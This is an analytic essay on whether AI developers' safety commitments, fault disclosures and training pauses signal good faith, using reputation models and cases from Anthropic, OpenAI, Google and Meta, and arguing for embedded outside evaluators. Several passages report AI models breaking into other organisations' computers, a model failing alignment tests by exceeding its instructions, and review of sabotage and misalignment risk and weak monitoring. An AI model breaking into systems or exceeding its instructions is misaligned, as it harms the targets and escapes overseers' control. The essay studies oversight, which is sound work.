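If the eighth car needs an engine, fitting one earns the honest mechanic 1 but ends the business. Doing a useless tune-up instead loses 2 but proves the mechanic's honesty, because the crook never does tune-ups. An honest mechanic with a discount factor above 0.75 prefers the tune-up. Drivers foresee this and stay away after seven engines, so the seventh engine now ends the business. The same reasoning then applies to that engine, to the sixth, and so on back to the first. As long as drivers would always hire a mechanic they knew to be honest, a patient honest mechanic whom they slightly suspect of being a crook never gets a customer.

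*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) identifies two properties behind this result. Observers can choose not to deal with the player, and every act that would make them want to deal with it might also be a sign of bad character. The problem may disappear if observers think it likely enough that the player is committed to good conduct.

Disclosing a fault could damage an AI developer's reputation even when disclosure is the right choice. Suppose its staff discover that a released model sometimes falsifies test results. The developer should withdraw the model and explain why. But careless developers have more faults to admit. If outsiders treat the disclosure mainly as evidence of carelessness, customers may leave, so even a careful developer has a reason to fix the fault quietly. Outsiders who expect this will learn little from a record without disclosures.

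The comparison is inexact because the dishonest mechanic replaces every engine, while an opportunistic developer would probably hide its faults. If outsiders believe that, disclosing faults counts in a developer's favour. How outsiders treat the first companies to disclose something serious therefore matters a great deal.

Emergencies create a similar difficulty. *Building Trust in Government* (Acharya, Grillo and Pei, 2021) models a government that needs to raise taxes in a crisis. If it handles the crisis well, citizens can't tell that there was one, and the high taxes look like plunder. Suppose crises come in one period in ten, the normal tax takes half of output, and an unmet crisis costs the government as much as the whole output is worth. If citizens saw the crises, they could always trust a patient government. Because they don't, they have to punish some justified taxes to deter plunder,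 and they can trust even a patient government in at most 91 per cent of periods.

A developer whose systems are under attack by thieves might be right to cut off all outside access, including that of its embedded evaluators. People who can't see the attack would see only that the company had shut out its inspectors, and they might become suspicious. It would help if one trusted outsider could confirm the attack in confidence, since the suspicion comes from not knowing why the company cut off access.

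Erasing old records is a less promising remedy. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that the honest mechanic is still ruined when customers see only recent periods, unless they see so few that they never learn enough to change their decisions.

Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, which gives long-lived overseers an advantage. A customer who reads about a fault may leave, but a regulator can keep dealing with the company, learn whether the disclosure was a good sign, and show other developers that honesty won't ruin them. It can also make disclosure compulsory, so that a developer no longer has to choose between reporting a fault and looking careful.

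## Whether developers have kept commitments that became costly

A sincere developer and an opportunist will both keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, so a company's record is informative only where keeping a promise came to require one. Few promises have reached that point so far.

The broadest survey of whether AI companies keep their promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), mostly covers promises that required little sacrifice. It scored 16 companies on whether they had kept eight voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from 15 of them in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect the weights of unreleased models, share information about risks, and report publicly what their models could and could not do.

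The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A promise about research on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. The researchers then gathered what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

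The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points there, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer to withhold details that could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the others hardly applied to companies that mostly don't build models. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the companies changed their behaviour or were already doing these things. They recommend that companies report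 publicly, about six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it.

The study is good evidence that outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised. It is much weaker evidence of whether companies keep promises when they are tempted to break them, because little in the commitments required anyone to give up a profitable project.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

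In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed for (Anthropic 2023). The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, each with its own required safeguards. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

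Anthropic said the policy would evolve and included a formal process for changing it. But the company also predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Its employees went further in conversation, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong,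 says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic gave up little at first by keeping to its policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short by October 2024. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Disclosing the lapses voluntarily was a good sign, but it required little sacrifice.

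The first expensive test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic kept its promise and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including filters that block dangerous biological content. The safeguards still cost the company business. Amodei says in his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, that the filters also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

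In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning tests were still missing.

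Both sides were right about the documents, since Anthropic had followed the policy then in force but had not done what it promised in 2023. The main version history did not mention that the promise had lapsed. Readers could find the change only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page. When asked what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it, the spokesperson said that the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it accountable. Time magazine had reported that the trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

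The other change, made on 14 May 2025, narrowed Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. There may be sound technical reasons for the change, since almost no company can stop a skilled employee who has authorised access. But Anthropic made it in the same month that it first had to meet the standard.

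### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

That month's version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, on 24 February 2026, the company removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

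Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might find the safeguards for the higher levels impossible to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have violated the spirit of the policy.

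Anthropic has replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. By April it had met two of the goals, and it later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. The company can still pause if it thinks it should.

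Anthropic's representatives emphasised different reasons elsewhere. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These explanations are compatible, because a pause does less good if less careful companies take the lead. But a company worried only about its market share would also mention competition.

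Anthropic's old policy, in a passage that thezvi quotes, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. The company removed the rule instead of invoking this exception, so no prior commitment now requires it to stop if it reaches such a threshold first.

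Most critics don't think Anthropic should pause only because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold it to account for making a promise it could not keep. Thezvi agrees and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled a reputation for honesty that depends on usually knowing what one will be able to deliver. Anthropic did not know this when it made its promise in 2023.

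Holden Karnofsky argued for the change inside the company. According to thezvi's summary, he thinks binding commitments are a mistake when a company knows too little to choose them well. This is a reasonable objection to rigid rules, and a developer that followed a harmful rule just to look consistent would not be showing benign intent. But without binding commitments, outsiders have little to rely on except the company's judgement.

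Some critics had seen a similar case before. In 2022, Anthropic employees told people that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Anthropic seems never to have published such a promise, and its defenders say it never made one. But people decided whether to support the company, and sometimes whether to work there, partly based on that impression, and thezvi found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had corrected it.

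### The November statement and Amodei's list

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, turned these complaints into an accusation of bad faith. It says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The word "quietly" fits Anthropic's handling of ASL-4 better than its removal of the pause, which it announced and explained at length.

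The statement's main accusation is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. There is evidence for the racing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports an estimate by METR, based on internal data and interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely with the help of AI. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, says that the company publicly describes this work as a danger but tells investors it is a "competitive advantage".

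Both descriptions could be sincere. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a departing Anthropic researcher who said that the company's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, this belief is a bigger problem for Anthropic than insincerity, because it justifies almost any amount of haste.

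Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement. Amodei's fullest defence of the company's record is his October reply to Calvin, which predates the statement but covers much of the same ground. He argued that Anthropic's costly choices for safety over the previous year far outweighed the faults Calvin listed, but conceded that it could have handled three of the matters better, including its letter to Congress about the hacking incidents and its draft bill.

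One of those choices was to delay Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work, so that companies could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. He estimates that the delay probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up something that, under the theory of reputation, an opportunist would value highly. But a company might also hold back a hacking tool because it feared lawsuits or government intervention, so an outsider would need to know what else was holding up the release before giving Anthropic full credit.

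The dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove certain restrictions on the military's use of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco report that the company refused to give way on AI-controlled weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. It stood to lose a $200 million contract and, more seriously, to be effectively blacklisted by the government. It did not back down, and The National reported in November that the legal battle was still going on. Anthropic did not choose the timing or the stakes of this test, and it could have ended the dispute by agreeing. AI researchers praised its stand, so the company gained something, but their approval is an unlikely reason to risk so much.

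Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in the same week. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two events, but together they make it hard to call the company simply principled or opportunistic. It stood by a refusal when an official demanded that it back down, but dropped a promise about what it would do in future. Thezvi puts more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promising to take one later, and the events of that week support this view.

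The evidence about regulation is more mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one the state passed. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Legislators and their staff would know which amendments Anthropic asked for, so publishing those requests could settle much of the dispute.

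Anthropic's draft federal bill has already provided one such test. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that since 2024 it had wanted Congress to override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He called the draft an early translation of the company's ideas and promised to revise the section on state law. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard was not very strong, and that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. A company can easily support regulation in general, so outsiders learn more from the clauses it proposes.

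Outsiders should also be cautious about reading approval into the silence of Anthropic's likely critics. Hiscott and Hendrycks claim that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages those organisations from criticising the company. Their newsletter comes from the group that led the November statement, and the claim may be exaggerated, but anyone counting endorsements should still check who funds the endorsers.

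### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic has more broken promises to examine partly because it made more specific promises. Penalising only broken promises rewards companies that promise little, so outsiders need to hold other developers to the same standard of conduct.

OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, which covered the period to the end of 2024. In April 2025, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. That month, OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The new version let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception, so neither company had promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did.

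OpenAI has also changed commitments built into its structure. It began as a non-profit, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to defend the non-profit's control. But it removed the caps on returns when it completed the reorganisation that October.

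OpenAI's most costly act of restraint came in September 2026, when it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers and says that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A Reuters report that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, added that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving a nearly finished model means giving up revenue and letting competitors catch up, so a developer with no interest in safety would have been tempted to release it.

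But the decision would also have made commercial sense. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was still recovering from the attack on Hugging Face. A day earlier, Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) had quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who responded to questions about the company's motives by mentioning another pause, in the training of its most advanced models. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's competence than about its intent because, whatever its reasons, the company had tests that could detect an unwanted disposition in its model and acted on the results.

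Google and Meta have faced fewer public tests of this kind. In 2025, Obsolete reported that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model and that the first version contained little detail. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such information. Publishing the report promptly would have required little sacrifice, so the delay suggests that the promise was a low priority. The delay is weaker evidence of what Google would do if a great deal of money were at stake.

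Meta earned no points for protecting model weights and was slow to publish a safety framework. Neither fact proves that it broke a costly promise. But Meta has given outsiders fewer commitments they can hold it to, which is a reason for them to be less confident in it.

### Who disclosed the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, four developers had to decide what to say after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Comparing their responses is fairer than comparing promises that only some of them had made, because admitting the break-ins was embarrassing for all four. The dates and details below come from KTVU.

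| Developer | Announcement | What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Its AI broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and an unknown security flaw | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, and OpenAI then attributed it to its own AI |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude broke into three organisations | Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,000 test runs |
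| Meta | 5 August | Its Muse model broke into another company during a test by Irregular, a security firm | Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access; it is unclear who raised the matter first |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini broke into three companies in May, after guessing a password or finding credentials online | Google disclosed the incidents after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |

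Anthropic's disclosure looks the most voluntary, because it came from the company's own search and nobody is known to have forced it. But it came only nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, any developer had reason to expect questions about its own models, and disclosing a problem is less damaging than having a journalist find it. Anthropic also declined to name the three organisations, which may have protected them but made its account harder to check. It deserves somewhat less credit because it later blamed misconfiguration in a letter to Congress.

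OpenAI's disclosure was partly voluntary. Hugging Face, the victim, already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter secret, but it did identify its own system as the intruder. How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on whether Hugging Face could have traced the attack without its help.

Google's disclosure was the least voluntary, and it came about four months after the events. If Google knew in May about the three break-ins by its model, it failed in candour by withholding information that the affected companies and the public had an interest in knowing. If it found out only when the newspaper asked, its monitoring had missed all three, which would be a failure of competence. An overseer would need Google's internal records to tell which happened.

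Outsiders may still not have a full list of incidents. In September the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. A record of disclosed incidents will always make developers look better than they are if they don't look for incidents or don't report them.

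### Telling bad faith from a change of mind

An opportunistic developer would drop a promise that became burdensome, but a sincere one might also drop it after learning it was a bad promise. Suppose an overseer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. Suppose it also expects an opportunist to drop a burdensome promise 90 per cent of the time, and a sincere developer to drop it 60 per cent of the time because circumstances have changed. If the developer drops the promise, the overseer's confidence that it is sincere should fall only from 50 to 40 per cent.

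Suppose the developer refuses a threatening demand from its government, and the overseer thinks a sincere developer would do so 60 per cent of the time and an opportunist 20 per cent. The overseer's confidence that the developer is sincere should then rise from 40 to 67 per cent. These percentages are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is over how often a sincere company would have acted as it did.

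An act is better evidence of intent if sincere developers and opportunists would perform it at very different rates. It helps to check whether a developer had new reasons for changing a commitment. Anthropic learned after 2023 that its tests gave ambiguous results, which is a good reason to rethink a rule based on them. But it already knew in 2023 that other companies might build dangerous models, and it had said that this would be no excuse. Competition is therefore a weaker justification for the change than the problem with the tests.

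The timing of a change also matters, though it can be hard to interpret. Two weeks before Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, it concluded that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Acting early let the company avoid breaking the commitment, but it also meant removing the commitment just before it might have applied. A revision made years earlier, when no model was close to a threshold, would have been much easier to accept as an honest change of view.

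A developer that learns from experience should sometimes find that its rules were too lax, and tighten them. Anthropic did so in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in 2026, when it gave its trust more power over outside reviews. But when it loosened the policy, by exempting insiders and removing the pause, it relieved itself of the requirements that would have been hardest to meet. That pattern counts against the company, although the hardest requirements are also the ones a sincere developer would be most likely to find impractical.

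Internal documents would help more than any of these clues. If memos from before a decision showed staff discussing whether a pause would reduce the danger and considering other costly safeguards to replace it, the case for an honest change of view would be strong. It would be weak if the memos showed them mainly discussing revenue and the next model's release date. Investors, employees and regulators could also compare what the company had told each of them.

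Kept promises need similar scrutiny. The overseer would want an independent estimate of what a delay cost the company, and would want to know whether the company would have delayed anyway because of a shortage of computing power, a legal risk or an unreliable product. Restraint that the company meant to keep private would be especially persuasive, since the company can't have chosen it to improve its image.

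The clearest test of Anthropic would be a long, expensive pause. Thezvi expects no such pause and has promised to admit the mistake publicly if one happens. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November is a small step toward one, but a company could accept a delay that short for many reasons. A pause long enough to let a rival overtake Anthropic would be much harder to explain as an attempt to get good publicity.

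## Whether outsiders can check what a developer does

Anthropic's six-week training delay counts in its favour only if it happened, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

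A blogger at techtrenches.dev asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay took place. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised another possibility, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data). It would then be spending these weeks on the later stages of training anyway, so the delay would be genuine but would hardly slow its work.

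In the meantime, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they don't seem to have seen it as a serious loss.

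The same blogger makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Safety work is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Amodei's essay does not mention anyone who will log which jobs used the new model.

### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. techtrenches.dev quotes the company telling investors that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", to better protect its weights against theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks of buying its shares. The blogger complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and, once the shares were trading, to everyone else as leadership on safety.

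But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable. Anthropic put the decision on record five weeks before the essay, in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors about something important. The blogger accepts this and believes Anthropic did delay something, but points out that the dates still come only from Anthropic.

Liability protects less against a false claim of delay than against most false statements. Investors usually sue because they have lost money, and a company that claimed a delay but secretly trained on schedule would be further ahead than they expected, so they would have a weaker case than if it had hidden a delay. The prospectus also can't establish why Anthropic waited. According to the blogger, the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, while the essay adds better alignment.

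### How much a check is worth

Bayes' rule shows what outsiders would gain from a check. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an overseer thinks a developer is equally likely to be benign or opportunistic, and expects 90 per cent of benign developers and 60 per cent of opportunists to announce a delay like this one. After the announcement, the probability that the developer is benign is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

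The announcement does little to raise the overseer's confidence because an opportunist can make it and carry on training. If the overseer can verify the delay, bluffing no longer works, and the only opportunists who announce one are those who really wait. Suppose that is 20 per cent of them. The probability then becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

Checks that catch only some bluffs have part of this effect. In the example, 40 per cent of opportunists would bluff if nobody checked. If the same share bluffed despite the checks and evaluators exposed half of them, the overseer would be 69 per cent confident after a delay that evaluators had not exposed as a bluff.

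| Quality of the check | Opportunists whose announcement stands | Probability that the developer is benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.60 |
| Exposes half of all bluffs | 40% | 0.69 |
| Deters or exposes every bluff | 20% | 0.82 |

Even a perfect check doesn't bring the probability close to 1, because some opportunists have their own reasons to delay. The probability also depends on the overseer's initial confidence. An overseer that started at only 10 per cent would reach 14 per cent on the announcement alone and 33 per cent after a perfect check.

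To verify Anthropic's delay, someone would need to see the training schedule from before the decision and records of how the company used its chips from November onwards. They would also need to know whether the data, chips and staff were ready in November, since a company gives up nothing by postponing a run that it could not have started. Only someone with access to the company's internal systems could check these things.

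### The proposal for embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 would have that access. They would check whether a company keeps to its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that produces them. He called such access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams.

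Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider with access to the company's systems can find out what it left out.

Later in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both promised to adopt the plan, the two companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

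### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

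On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

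These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Few evaluators have METR's terms, however. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier.

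### What OpenAI has put in place

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table compares four of the two companies' arrangements, using details from NDTV, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

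| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Findings without approval, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological risks | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Code, data and training results for agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
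| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and transcripts of earlier runs | Findings on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it can ask for more access as it works and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

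Apollo Research's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

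Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose OpenAI announced a training delay and an engineer told Apollo that the original date had never been realistic. Apollo could not report this on the engineer's word alone. It could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which would at least warn readers that evidence was missing.

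The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also gave OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* puts more weight on political pressure, because OpenAI had just signed the accord and California had sued it over the conduct of its agents. OpenAI may also have been sincere, but a company under this much pressure would have had reason to admit some evaluators whatever its intentions.

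### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR was reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk before METR staff worked on site at the company. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR described its methods in an appendix and committed to revising its review if the published version changed in ways that affected its opinion.

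On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from very low to low. METR's best guess was that "low" was right for July 2026, the period the report covered. thezvi wrote in a heading that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

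METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reassurance therefore lasts only until a later model is capable enough to do such harm, and Anthropic's faster pace brings that point closer.

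METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence so far that access to unpublished material makes a difference, because it changed a competent outsider's view in a direction unfavorable to the company.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an overseer is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods would report a low risk 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 70 per cent of the time if it were not. After such a report, the overseer should be only 84 per cent sure. METR could much more easily check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures than find out what the models were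 disposed to do.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to that standard. It takes no money from AI companies, but Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that the companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its work at OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

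Accenture's independence is more doubtful. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership that dates from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator in Accenture's position could lose its joint business with the developer, as well as its fee, by publishing a damaging report.

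Critics also question METR's personal connections to Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), citing the New York Post, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's. The article is openly hostile, but the concern is reasonable because people tend to go easier on friends. Still, what METR publishes is a better guide to its independence than who its founders knew. Its October verdict is some evidence of independence, because it was unwelcome to a company about to sell shares. Its finding that Anthropic was speeding up is weaker evidence, because it alarmed safety researchers but may have appealed to investors.

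The companies still decide whom to admit, and OpenAI approves each of Transluce's embedded staff. It can reasonably screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company with something to hide could use the same power to keep out its most persistent critics. An opportunistic developer would look for a lenient evaluator, so outsiders can give more weight to a good report if someone else chose the evaluator.

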